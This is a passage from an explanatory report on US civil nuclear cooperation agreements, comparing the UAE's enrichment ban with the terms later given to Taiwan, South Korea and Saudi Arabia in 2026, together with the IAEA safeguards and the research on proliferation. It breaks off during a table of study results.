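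This arrangement should work well against an open breach, because a commercial-size enrichment plant is hard to hide and its existence alone would violate Article 7. A small secret workshop would be harder to detect. The best public evidence that the UAE has none is the IAEA's broader conclusion, which the country received for four consecutive years up to 2025.

### The UAE after the Saudi agreement

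In July 2026, the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that leaves open a path to enrichment and does not require the Additional Protocol. Both terms look more favourable than the UAE's, so the equal-terms clause in the UAE's agreement should apply by the time the Saudi agreement takes effect.

The UAE's public response has been cautious. In September 2026 its delegation attended the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna, and the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan ran the headline *الإمارات تجدد التزامها الاستخدام السلمي والآمن للطاقة النووية* (2026), or "The UAE renews its commitment to the peaceful and safe use of nuclear energy". That wording does not rule out enrichment, since a government that wanted to enrich uranium for reactor fuel would also call its programme peaceful.

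Outside observers have focused on what the UAE could do. In a CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs (2026), the Israeli researcher Yoel Guzansky said the Saudi deal will weaken the Emirati model. The researcher Nour Eid, in an interview with the German broadcaster DW, also pointed to the equal-terms clause, but said the UAE had always pursued nuclear power more for prestige than for military ambitions. None of these accounts mentions an Emirati request for consultations over the Saudi terms.

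According to Ganapathy's *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, the UAE already raised the issue after the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium. The clause covers only American agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation. The Saudi agreement plainly is one, but the Iran deal was not, so the UAE's legal position was weaker then.

Ganapathy does not expect the UAE to seek new terms immediately, but thinks it would react if Saudi Arabia used the opening to enrich uranium. The UAE has reasons to wait. It can buy fuel abroad, it benefits from its reputation for restraint, and it has expressed interest in small modular reactors, which the United States is keen to export. The clause sets no deadline, so the UAE can first see whether Saudi Arabia gets an enrichment plant.

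## Why have so few other states accepted the same terms?

Taiwan is the only other American partner known to have made a binding promise not to enrich or reprocess. Jordan refused to make one, Vietnam offered a statement of intent instead, and South Korea has spent more than a decade seeking American permission to enrich and reprocess. Most of these governments had no enrichment or reprocessing plants to give up, but they objected to surrendering a right, especially one that others had kept. In December 2013 the United States announced that it would not require the promise of every partner.

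### What later partners signed

| Partner | Agreement signed | Terms on enrichment and reprocessing |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | None | Jordan refused to renounce them |
| Taiwan | December 2013 | Binding ban |
| Vietnam | May 2014 | Non-binding statement that it intends to buy fuel abroad |
| South Korea | June 2015 | No ban; a joint commission can consider enrichment below 20% |
| Philippines | November 2023 | No binding ban reported |
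| Singapore | July 2024 | No binding ban reported |
| Thailand | January 2025 | No binding ban reported |
| Saudi Arabia | July 2026 | No ban, and a possible path to enrichment |

Jordan has its own uranium deposits and wanted to keep the option of enriching it. Jordan is still missing from the list of American agreements that Kerr and Nikitin updated in September 2026. The United States therefore got neither the renunciation nor the consent rights that an ordinary agreement would have given it.

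Taiwan's agreement with the United States also contains the UAE's ban on enrichment and reprocessing. The Arms Control Association counts it as a gold standard agreement, although Kerr and Nikitin write that no other American agreement contains the ban. In the text that the White House sent to Congress in January 2014, the preamble only notes Taiwan's intent to rely on the fuel market, but Article 7 forbids the Taiwanese authorities, and anyone acting there with their knowledge, to possess "sensitive nuclear facilities" or engage in enrichment or reprocessing. After a material violation, the United States may stop cooperating and demand its goods back.

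In some ways Taiwan's terms are stricter than the UAE's. The agreement has no end date. It treats all nuclear material and equipment in Taiwan as if the United States had supplied it, and new supplies from any country need the written consent of both sides. The American veto therefore covers Taiwan's whole nuclear programme.

Taiwan had little choice. American companies had supplied all its reactors, and the United States supplied all their fuel. Taiwan can't formally join the NPT because its status is disputed. The agreement under which the IAEA inspects it lasts only as long as its cooperation agreement with the United States. If both lapsed, the IAEA could keep checking existing material, but new nuclear trade that required safeguards would stop. The ban also matched Taiwan's existing policy.

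Vietnam's pledge to rely on foreign fuel is only a political commitment in the agreement's preamble. Vietnam could break it without breaching the agreement by enriching its own uranium in non-American machines. At a January 2014 hearing, published as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Section 123* (2015), Senator Bob Corker asked why a country willing to buy its fuel abroad would not say so in binding language. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, said he would not have wanted to waste bargaining power on a plant that Vietnam was not planning. The United States and Russia had helped remove highly enriched uranium from Vietnam in 2013, and Vietnam brought its Additional Protocol into force during the negotiations.

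South Korea wanted more freedom than its 1974 agreement with the United States allowed. According to Varnum, in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation as Nonproliferation*, South Korea argued that an advanced nuclear state and emerging exporter should be able to enrich and reprocess American-supplied material. The United States wanted to keep the existing terms, and the two governments extended the old agreement by two years while they negotiated. Under the new agreement, signed in June 2015, the two governments can agree through a joint commission to let South Korea enrich American uranium to below 20%. Kim (2026), in a commentary for the Korea Economic Institute, recalls that South Korea had wanted consent in advance but did not get it.

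The American position changed in November 2025. In a joint fact sheet after a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Lee Jae Myung, the United States expressed support for a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, but it did not consent to any particular plant. According to *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026), formal talks to carry out the summit agreements opened in Seoul on 2 June 2026. In July the South Korean news agency Newspim reported that progress on enrichment and reprocessing was much slower than expected. South Korea is also seeking nuclear-powered submarines. In *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (Lee, 2026), the former American official Eliot Kang warned that talk of nuclear arms could complicate matters.

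The agreements with the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand entered into force in 2024 and 2025, and all three countries have an Additional Protocol. If Kerr and Nikitin are right that the Emirati ban is nearly unique, none of the three has made a binding renunciation. Kerr and Nikitin's mistake about Taiwan is a reason for some caution, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2018), a fact sheet updated in September 2026, also mentions only the UAE's renunciation. Saudi Arabia is the latest country to sign an agreement, which the Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced on 22 July.

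### The decision to proceed case by case

In January 2012 Poneman and Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, wrote to Congress that they would decide case by case how to handle enrichment and reprocessing in future agreements, considering "a partner's domestic policies and laws, proliferation concerns, and negotiability". The last criterion matters because if negotiators ask for a renunciation only where they expect to get one, they will mostly get promises from states that did not want to enrich.

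Members of Congress attacked the letter, and the administration began another policy review, which ended in the December 2013 announcement. At the hearing a month later, Corker complained that American negotiators did not even ask for the gold standard at the start of every negotiation. Thomas Countryman, an assistant secretary of state, replied that many countries would rather have no agreement than "renounce forever a theoretical right". Without an agreement, the United States would have no consent rights in those countries. Poneman said a perfect policy applied to none of the market would be "a perfect failure".

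Several bills would have made renunciation the rule. The best known was H.R. 1280, sponsored by Representatives Ileana Ros-Lehtinen and Howard Berman, who had both pressed for stricter terms with the UAE. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2011. It would also have required partners to belong to a long list of treaties, including the Chemical Weapons Convention, and to get American consent before letting third parties into facilities that used American supplies. The administration pointed out that the consent requirement would give the United States a veto over IAEA inspectors. Varnum reports that the nuclear industry spent millions of dollars lobbying against such bills. The House Rules Committee kept H.R. 1280 from a vote, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Ros-Lehtinen introduced another such bill, H.R. 5357, in 2018, but American law still does not require the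 renunciation.

Corker suggested a milder change, in which gold standard agreements would keep the present procedure but any other agreement would need a vote of approval from Congress. This would give negotiators a reason to go beyond the nine legal requirements. Partners could still refuse the gold standard, but the President would have to persuade Congress that the exception was worthwhile. The more recent proposals that Kerr and Nikitin cite, a Senate bill and an amendment in the current Congress, concern the Additional Protocol instead.

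### Rights and unequal treatment

A government may refuse to renounce enrichment even if it has no plans to enrich. Varnum interviewed people in Ankara and Istanbul about Turkey's agreement with the United States, which entered into force in 2008 without a renunciation. Turkey considered enrichment a right under Article IV of the NPT, and saw American efforts to restrict it as discrimination and disguised protectionism. One interviewee argued that the present government should not decide for future generations, who might depend on nuclear power. Varnum concluded that Turkey would have rejected the gold standard. The United States still used the ordinary agreement as leverage, holding it back for almost eight years after signature until it was satisfied with Turkey's export controls.

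The argument from Article IV is rather weak legally, since the UAE made its promise without giving up the right to enrich. But Turkey could turn down a contract without proving that it had that right.

The charge of protectionism also has some basis. Senator Edward Markey analysed the export licences issued under American cooperation agreements since 1996 and found that fuel accounted for 86% of the exports. Markey, who supported the gold standard, told the committee that limiting the spread of fuel-making technology also limited competition for the industry's main source of export revenue. The United States therefore benefits commercially from the restraint it asks of others, though this does not prove that commerce is its motive.

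The unequal treatment is harder to justify. The United States has given Japan, India and the European Atomic Energy Community broad advance consent to reprocess American-supplied material, although India is outside the NPT. At the hearing, Senator Robert Menendez asked why the UAE, an ally, should give up enrichment when an interim deal would let Iran keep some. Poneman answered that the aim in both cases was as little enrichment as possible, but that Iran was starting from a much more advanced programme. That answer makes sense if the aim is to reduce the number of centrifuges, but it also means that a state can get better terms by building an enrichment plant before it negotiates.

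Every exception gives the next government a precedent to cite. Markey predicted that Vietnam's easier terms would strengthen South Korea's case, but Countryman disagreed. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (July 2026) used the Saudi agreement to argue that South Korea deserved more freedom. South Korea's demand is older than both agreements, but these precedents have made it harder for the United States to explain a refusal.

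### Do strict terms lose sales?

Countryman warned that a blanket rule would drive new nuclear states "into the arms of suppliers with lower nonproliferation standards". Rival suppliers do ask for less. Varnum found that most of them use the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines as their conditions, and that many approve sales one at a time without an overall agreement. Countryman said that Russia had strong export controls but that its agreements lacked the kind of language found in American ones.

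It is unclear whether American conditions have lost American companies many sales. The US share of the non-Communist market for enriched uranium fell from 100% in 1969 to 50% in 1987 and about 10% in 2008. This happened before the UAE signed its agreement, so the gold standard cannot have caused it. The stricter legal requirements of 1978 might have contributed, but new producers, including the European company Urenco, had also entered the market.

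The reactor figures from the hearing are more than a decade old and of little use for judging today's market, but they describe the market when officials chose the case-by-case policy. Of the 71 reactors then under construction worldwide, 16 were Russian designs, 11 were American, four were French, and 20 were Chinese reactors being built in China. Four of the American designs were Westinghouse reactors in China, which already had enrichment and reprocessing, so the gold standard would not have affected that sale.

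The cases of India and the UAE suggest that finance, price and liability matter more to sales than the terms on enrichment, though two cases can't prove much. India received unusually generous terms in 2008, partly in the hope of reactor contracts for American companies. More than five years later, Corker complained that the contracts had not appeared and quoted a newspaper editorial that blamed India's rules on suppliers' liability for accidents. The UAE accepted the strictest terms. South Korean companies won the main contract there, but American companies had supplied goods and services worth roughly $2 billion by 2018, according to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the gold standard. Poneman said that foreign competitors could offer state loans on a scale that American companies often could not match.

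The argument is stronger for a country like Jordan, which refuses the terms outright. American companies cannot sell reactors there without an agreement, but they lose a sale only if the country builds a reactor and would have chosen an American one. Markey put exports of reactor technology under these agreements at less than 1% of the industry's profits.

If all the main suppliers demanded a renunciation, buyers could not avoid it by going elsewhere. Henry Sokolski, who runs a non-proliferation research centre, proposed that the United States press foreign suppliers to adopt the standard, and some supporters would make adoption a condition of access to the American nuclear market. Varnum doubted that France would believe a threat to deny it access, because the French and American industries depend on each other. The threat would be even less credible against South Korea now. An American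 official told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that Korean companies were almost mandatory partners in the planned American nuclear expansion (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

### Who accepts the standard?

Supporters of the gold standard reply that a state with no plan to enrich loses little by promising not to. The economics support this argument. Poneman told the committee that an enrichment plant costs about $4 billion or more, and cited a 2003 MIT study that found a country needs roughly 25,000 megawatts of nuclear power to justify one. The UAE's four reactors have a capacity of about 5,600 megawatts. Poneman said South Korea was the only country without commercial enrichment that came close to the threshold.

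Promising not to enrich may still be politically difficult. Foreign officials had told Poneman that nobody in their countries wanted to enrich until the Americans raised the subject. When Corker asked whether shorter agreements would help, Poneman preferred to keep them long, since they carry the other controls, but thought states might be more willing to give up enrichment if they could revisit the decision after ten years. A temporary promise would also partly answer the Turkish objection about future generations.

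However, if a state gives up little by making the promise, the promise probably has little effect on what it does. Poneman said that the UAE "did not care" about enrichment and mainly wanted to set a good example. Taiwan was in no position to refuse. South Korea, which had the best commercial case for an enrichment plant, did not accept the standard, and neither did Saudi Arabia. The states that accept the standard tend to be those that do not want to enrich or that depend too heavily on the United States to refuse, so the number of them is a poor measure of how many enrichment plants the standard has prevented. Refusal is also weak evidence of an interest in weapons, since Turkey objected on principle without any near-term plan to enrich.

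Countryman's defence of ordinary agreements has the same weakness. He told the committee that these agreements had prevented or discouraged partners from enriching uranium, even without a ban. But he also said that enrichment made no economic sense for most countries, so most of those partners would probably not have enriched uranium anyway.

A binding renunciation is most useful if a government later changes its mind. Markey reminded the committee that the Ford and Carter administrations had planned to sell reactors to Iran under the Shah, a few years before the revolution. When a similar worry was raised about Vietnam, Countryman replied that no legal promise would matter if al-Qaeda took over the country. That is surely right about a revolution, but a government can also become interested in enrichment because a neighbour builds a plant or a national laboratory lobbies for one. If it still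 needs American fuel and parts then, it has to weigh losing them against having the plant.

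## What did the United States accept from Saudi Arabia in 2026?

In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement that leaves Saudi Arabia free to pursue uranium enrichment and may lead to an American-supplied enrichment plant there. The United States let Saudi Arabia accept a separate safeguards agreement instead of an Additional Protocol. The safeguards agreement gives IAEA inspectors some of the Protocol's rights, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. The 123 agreement meets the nine requirements of American law, so it can take effect without Congress voting to approve it.

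The two governments had been talking for more than a decade. According to the Arms Control Association, earlier attempts stalled because Saudi Arabia would accept neither the Protocol nor a ban on enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands. Marco Rubio had earlier written a bill with Edward Markey, when he was a senator, that would have required Saudi Arabia to accept both. He was Secretary of State when he and Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent the President the memorandum on the new agreement.

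### Signature and review

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The administration tells Congress that it will not require the Protocol |
| 16 July 2026 | President Trump approves the text |
| 20 and 22 July | Wright signs, then the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman |
| 24 August | The administration sends the agreement to Congress |
| October | The two governments formally ask the IAEA to carry out the inspections |
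| 18 November | The safeguards text is awaiting approval by the IAEA's board |

House Document 119-191 contains the agreement, which Congress almost certainly received on 24 August. The Arms Control Association gives that date, which is on the letter to the Speaker of the House, and adds that the Congressional Record noted the documents on 27 August. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), gives 24 July.

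Congress's 90-day review would have ended on 22 November if every day from 24 August had counted, but days during longer adjournments do not count. On 3 December AGSI expected the agreement to take effect later that month. That is plausible, though the date could slip. The UAE's agreement took effect two months after Congress finished its review. If the 90 days are not over when this Congress ends on 3 January, the count restarts in a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

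On 7 September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the safeguards agreement would go to the agency's board for approval once the details were final (Murphy, 2026, *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*). The formal request followed in October (Dunya News, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog says US-Saudi nuclear agreement 'satisfactory'*). The two countries may not begin any nuclear cooperation until the safeguards agreement is in place, which requires the board's approval. By December the 123 agreement had taken effect, but that alone did not allow American companies to start shipping reactor parts.

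### The path to an enrichment plant

The agreement does not promise Saudi Arabia an enrichment plant. It sets out a procedure that could end in one:

1. When the agreement takes effect, the two governments begin a two-year study of enrichment and conversion (the step that turns uranium concentrate into the gas that centrifuges need).
2. After the study, they consult on whether to transfer sensitive plants or technology, and on the approvals each would need at home.
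3. They must agree in writing before anyone enriches uranium that the United States supplied or that American-supplied equipment produced.
4. A Saudi plant using American technology could then enrich uranium to 5%.
5. To go higher, up to 20%, the governments must first complete a second study of enrichment at that level.

The United States can still refuse at the third step, but the terms of the study favour enrichment. Officials may explore ways to "support the long-term commercial feasibility" of enrichment in both countries. They must also consider the proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could inspect the plant effectively.

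On commercial grounds alone, the study should probably advise against an enrichment plant. Saudi Arabia plans two large reactors at Duwaiheen, near its borders with Qatar and the UAE, totaling 2,800 megawatts. According to the MIT study Poneman cited to the Senate, that is about a ninth of the nuclear capacity that would justify an enrichment plant. Saudi uranium would not help the commercial case much either. A joint publication of the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency called some of the country's deposits "severely uneconomic" to mine and others only inferred. The Saudi answer is exports. In 2023 Prince Abdulaziz said the kingdom wanted the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and would sell fuel abroad as well as use it at home, but it would then be competing with established producers.

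The 5% ceiling is less protective than it sounds, because enriching uranium to 5% takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade. On Carlson's figures, a plant large enough to fuel the two planned reactors could instead make about 75 significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium a year. The ceiling's main benefit is to make cheating easier to recognise, because the plant's operators would have to explain any particles inspectors found that were enriched well above 5%.

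As is usual with American consent rights, the written consent also doesn't cover Saudi Arabia enriching its own uranium in centrifuges from another country. Nothing else in the published terms prevents this, though Article 7 of the UAE's agreement would forbid it.

### The reported black-box plant and the confidential letters

Some of the most discussed terms are not in the published text. According to press reports, the United States would build, and possibly run, a "black box" plant in Saudi Arabia, so that Saudi staff would have no direct access to the centrifuges. The Wall Street Journal also reported that if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium on its own or with another supplier, but only after ten years.

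Along with the agreement, Congress received two confidential letters on how to implement it. One reportedly gives preference to American suppliers. The Arms Control Association suspects that the letters also contain the black-box plan and the ten-year wait, and wants the administration to publish the letters.

If the ten-year wait exists and binds Saudi Arabia, it goes beyond what American law requires of a partner. It would be a temporary renunciation, close to the ten-year promise that Poneman discussed with senators in 2014. Saudi Arabia might give up little by waiting. The UAE needed almost fifteen years from its reactor contract to its fourth working reactor, so the Saudi programme may have little use for enriched uranium before the wait ends. It is also hard for other governments or the public to hold anyone to a promise in a secret letter.

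A plant with American operators would be a stricter arrangement than the usual black box, which the buyer runs itself. The Arms Control Association still sees several ways for information to get out. Saudi officials would take part in the joint study, the Saudi nuclear regulator might need technical details to judge the plant's safety, and the government would have to describe the plant to the IAEA. Saudi Arabia could also seize the plant after a quarrel with Washington. War would endanger it too, and Iran's drone launch towards Barakah in May 2026 shows that this is a real possibility in the Gulf.

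It is also unclear which American technology would be supplied as a black box. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, and it has little civil enrichment capacity of its own. The centrifuges in Urenco's American plant came from Europe as a black box, so the United States probably could not transfer them on its own. The agreement allows for technologies that still need development or demonstration in the United States. If Saudi Arabia helped develop one, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's black-box rule would apply only when the partners were about to deploy a prototype. Saudi engineers might already know a lot about the technology by then.

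### How the inspections compare with the Protocol

The safeguards agreement copies parts of the Additional Protocol closely, including the notice periods. The differences are mostly about where the rules apply.

| Subject | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | Nuclear sites, mines, research, factories and, to settle a question, any other location | "Covered sites", where the two countries cooperate |
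| Notice of a visit | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are already on the site | The same |
| Buildings to describe | All buildings on every nuclear site | Buildings where cooperation takes place |
| Research to declare | Fuel-cycle research anywhere, even if it uses no nuclear material | Fuel-cycle research at covered sites |
| Manufacturing to declare | Listed equipment made anywhere in the country | Equipment and material related to the cooperation |
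| Uranium mines and ore plants | Location, status and capacity | Apparently nothing, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Trade | Exports of listed equipment, and confirmation of imports on request | Imports from the United States, and exports of covered material |
| Future plans | Ten years, with general plans for the fuel cycle | Ten years |
| Timing of declarations | Within 180 days, then yearly | The same |
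| Environmental samples | At nuclear sites and at other locations the IAEA names; over a wide area if the board approves the method | At specific locations on covered sites |
| Undeclared places | The IAEA may request access to settle a question | No clear right; the two governments consult the IAEA |

At a covered site, inspectors would have nearly all the powers the Protocol provides. They could arrive at short notice, take samples and check whether Saudi Arabia's information was complete. The IAEA decides how often to visit, but it must keep visits to the minimum it needs. These inspections should work well against the diversion of material from an American-built plant.

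The last row shows the most important difference. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the United States and Saudi Arabia must "immediately consult" the IAEA on how to resolve it. The Arms Control Association reads this as giving inspectors no right to go anywhere else. To check a suspicious building in another part of the country, the IAEA would have to rely on a special inspection, a rarely used measure under the ordinary safeguards agreement. South Korea twice turned inspectors away from its laser laboratory before its Protocol took effect, and Saudi Arabia could do much the same at a laboratory outside the cooperation. The IAEA also cannot draw its broader conclusion for a country without a Protocol.

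The American proliferation assessment mentions questions that inspectors might want to pursue. Saudi Arabia has denied reports that it worked with China on a plant to make uranium concentrate, and it declined to comment on reports of "an undeclared nuclear site" near al Uyaynah. There is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations. But the safeguards agreement would not obviously help the IAEA settle either matter, because neither involves American cooperation.

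Grossi has described the arrangement more favourably than its text seems to warrant. In September he said that, for sensitive activities, the IAEA would have powers "very, very similar" to the Protocol's. In November he told the board that inspectors would get access to "any sites" for conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing in Saudi Arabia. But the text quoted by the Arms Control Association requires such work to take place on a covered site only if it is "undertaken pursuant to the Nuclear Cooperation Agreement". AGSI also concludes that other future Saudi plants would fall outside the arrangement. An independent Saudi enrichment plant would still be subject to ordinary safeguards, but not necessarily to the additional rules.

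Grossi told reporters that Saudi Arabia had agreed to further voluntary measures, which might narrow the gap. He called the result "very satisfactory" but acknowledged that the Protocol gives more access. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report, points out that Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and needs the United States at least not to oppose him. His candidacy is a reason to rely on the text rather than on his praise, although an IAEA chief who wants access to a new nuclear programme has other reasons to welcome a partial agreement.

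### Would Saudi Arabia meet the 2011 criteria?

The United States has so far agreed only to study enrichment, so it does not yet have to apply the Nuclear Suppliers Group's criteria for a transfer. If it had to decide today, Saudi Arabia would fail at least one of the six:

| Criterion | Saudi position | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to the NPT and complies fully | Member since 1988; no evidence of a violation | Yes |
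| No open safeguards problem | Comprehensive agreement in force, with no known finding of a serious breach | Apparently |
| Follows the group's guidelines and has reported effective export controls | Lacks comprehensive export controls, according to the American assessment | No |
| Agreement with the supplier on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and transfers to third countries | Part of the 123 agreement | Yes, once in force |
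| Promise to guard the plant and material | Part of the 123 agreement | Yes, once in force |
| Commitment to safety standards and conventions | Says that the agreement includes the highest international safety standards | Probably |

Saudi Arabia has been slow to accept safeguards, but this delay doesn't count as an open breach under the second criterion. It signed its comprehensive safeguards agreement in June 2005 (IAEA, *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy*, 2009), and the agreement has been in force since 2009. According to the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), Saudi Arabia did not give up its small quantities protocol until 31 December 2024, after repeated requests from the IAEA. By then, an Argentine company had been working on a research reactor there.

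The export control finding is more serious. The administration told Congress that Saudi Arabia "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". Saudi Arabia might try to meet the criterion by sending the Security Council a favourable report, but the United States could hardly accept that report after telling Congress the opposite. The enrichment study takes two years, which gives Saudi Arabia time to pass a proper export control law and train officials to enforce it.

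Saudi Arabia would also need an Additional Protocol or a substitute that fits the "pending this" exception. There is a reasonable argument that the US-Saudi safeguards agreement would qualify. The exception allows "appropriate safeguards agreements" and seems to mention regional systems only as an example. The IAEA would carry out the Saudi arrangement, and its board may well approve it. Argentina and Brazil have relied on the same wording since 2011 without signing a protocol.

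The argument against a transfer is stronger given the purpose of the exception, which was meant for arrangements like the joint system of Argentina and Brazil. That system covers all nuclear material in both countries, while the Saudi arrangement covers only places where Saudi Arabia works with its own supplier. "Pending" also implies that the buyer is on its way to a Protocol, but Saudi Arabia has refused one for years. Grossi said only that "perhaps this will be the case in the future". A determined American administration could defend a transfer under the rule's wording, but other members would have good reason to object that the Protocol is no longer much of a condition if any supplier can write a safeguards agreement for its own exports and call it appropriate.

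The Arms Control Association notes that the public assessment does not discuss the effect of departing from the group's guidelines. Other members could raise the issue when the United States consults them before a transfer.

### Is it better than no agreement?

The administration's case is partly commercial. In its November 2025 report to Congress, it said it wanted 20 nuclear business deals around the world and that the Saudi one could be worth billions of dollars, according to the Associated Press' *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*. The Department of Energy describes a partnership lasting decades. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors and the whole fuel cycle, which should favour American companies. But the two governments can add any company to the list of qualified suppliers, including non-American ones, and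 it is unclear how the rule would affect the French, South Korean, Russian and Chinese companies already invited to bid for the first two reactors. In India, where the Bush administration also hoped for reactor sales, no American company has sold a reactor since 2008.

The strategic case for the agreement is that Saudi Arabia will build a nuclear programme with or without it. Saudi officials have long said they could turn to China or Russia instead, and Al-Monitor (2026) notes that those countries' non-proliferation standards differ from America's. The agreement gives the United States 30 years of consent rights, inspections at short notice and a say over any plant it helps to build. In its assessment, the administration concludes that the agreement has "strong nonproliferation terms" and cites Saudi Arabia's repeated commitment to the NPT.

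This argument is fairly good for reactors, which Saudi Arabia could buy from four other suppliers, but much weaker for enrichment. Russia and China have worked with the kingdom for years without supplying enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and both would probably rather sell fuel than help a customer make it. Rosatom, the Russian state company, prefers reactor contracts that include fuel for the plant's whole life. American fuel companies would also lose sales if Saudi Arabia made its own fuel. The United States might even have to divert scarce enrichment capacity just as its law ends imports of Russian fuel after 2028.

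Critics worry most about what Saudi leaders have said about Iran. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman told CBS in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". Two Saudi foreign ministers have made similar remarks. The American assessment calls such statements "concerning" but also cites the kingdom's peaceful commitments. The Arms Control Association does not find this reassuring, especially since the assessment does not properly explain why Saudi Arabia refuses the Protocol. The complaint is fair, because inspectors need to look beyond the declared plants when a government has publicly named the circumstances in which it would want a bomb.

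The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wants Trump to withdraw the agreement and negotiate a new one that bans conversion, enrichment and reprocessing and requires the Protocol. FDD (2026) also warns that China and Russia may start to offer enrichment with their reactors once the United States does. It criticises the assessment for not covering whether Turkey, Egypt or the UAE would want the same. This is especially relevant to the UAE, whose own agreement promises equal terms. The case for renegotiation is clearly weak because Saudi Arabia refused these conditions for more than a decade. If the United States withdrew the agreement, Saudi Arabia would probably develop a programme without American consent rights, though enrichment might be further off.

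Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) recommends that Congress let the agreement through while the United States works to reduce its risks. Under the enrichment procedure, the United States could do this by refusing its written consent until Saudi Arabia had a Protocol in force and working export controls, much as it withheld exports from the UAE until the UAE's Protocol took effect. This would work only if a future administration were willing to refuse consent after two years of joint study.

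Congress can also add conditions. A joint resolution approving the agreement could require Saudi Arabia to join the Protocol before any export. Congress once made exports to China depend on a certificate that China was meeting non-proliferation conditions. But Trump could veto such a measure, as he could a resolution of disapproval, and FDD itself calls the two-thirds majorities needed to override him a "remote prospect". The incoming Congress could more easily slow the cooperation through hearings and its control of the budget.

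### The demand that Saudi Arabia recognise Israel

On 23 July, the day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote on social media that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the UAE, Bahrain and other states established relations with Israel. The agreement he had approved a week earlier contains no such condition, and the administration later sent it to Congress unchanged. White House officials still say cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins. Saudi officials have avoided contradicting them in public.

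The demand does not legally bind Saudi Arabia, but the administration could enforce it by delaying the agreement's entry into force or the approvals that American companies need before they export. Dumbacher, in *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, thought the demand put the agreement's near future in doubt. The demand could also weaken the non-proliferation terms. If Saudi Arabia recognised Israel despite considerable political damage to itself, it would expect the United States to deliver what it had agreed to, and an American request for the Additional Protocol would then look like a second condition for the same reactors.

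## Have supply conditions worked, and what happened when they were broken?

Supply conditions have helped stop a few weapons programmes, mainly in states that relied on the United States for protection as well as reactor fuel. South Korea and Taiwan are the best examples. India is the best-known failure. It made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada, and when the United States later withheld fuel for a different plant, France supplied the fuel instead. Researchers who have compared many countries disagree about whether civil nuclear trade spreads weapons, and none of their studies separates the effect of the conditions from the effect of the trade.

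### Does civil nuclear trade spread weapons?

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) gives the most pessimistic answer. It compares more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements, signed by pairs of governments between 1950 and 2000, with the record of weapons programmes. Countries that received civil help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. The pattern held even for training scientists and supplying research or power reactors, probably because having nuclear engineers and laboratories already makes a bomb cheaper to build, and so more tempting to a leader who feels threatened. Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

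Counting agreements has drawbacks. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed an agreement related to nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Causation might also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to seek civil help.

Four researchers challenged the article the next year in an exchange with Fuhrmann, *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, attributes the risk to sensitive transfers, while Fuhrmann attributes it to peaceful cooperation agreements in general, according to Gartzke and Kroenig (2014). Kroenig uses "sensitive transfers" to mean transfers of enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. If he is right, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 criteria cover the exports that matter most, but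 if Fuhrmann is right, even an ordinary reactor sale adds some risk.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors instead of agreements. Nicholas Miller, also a political scientist, recorded for each country and year from 1954 to 2000 whether it had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme in the following year. Other parts of the study compare states that were already pursuing weapons:

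| Measure | No energy programme | Energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of starting a weapons programme, counting only operating reactors | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| The same, counting reactors under construction too | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| States pursuing weapons that acquired them | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American intelligence assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| American intelligence assessments that overestimated one | 15.2% | 48.1% |
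| Years of pursuing weapons in which the state faced American sanctions | 8.9% | 29% |

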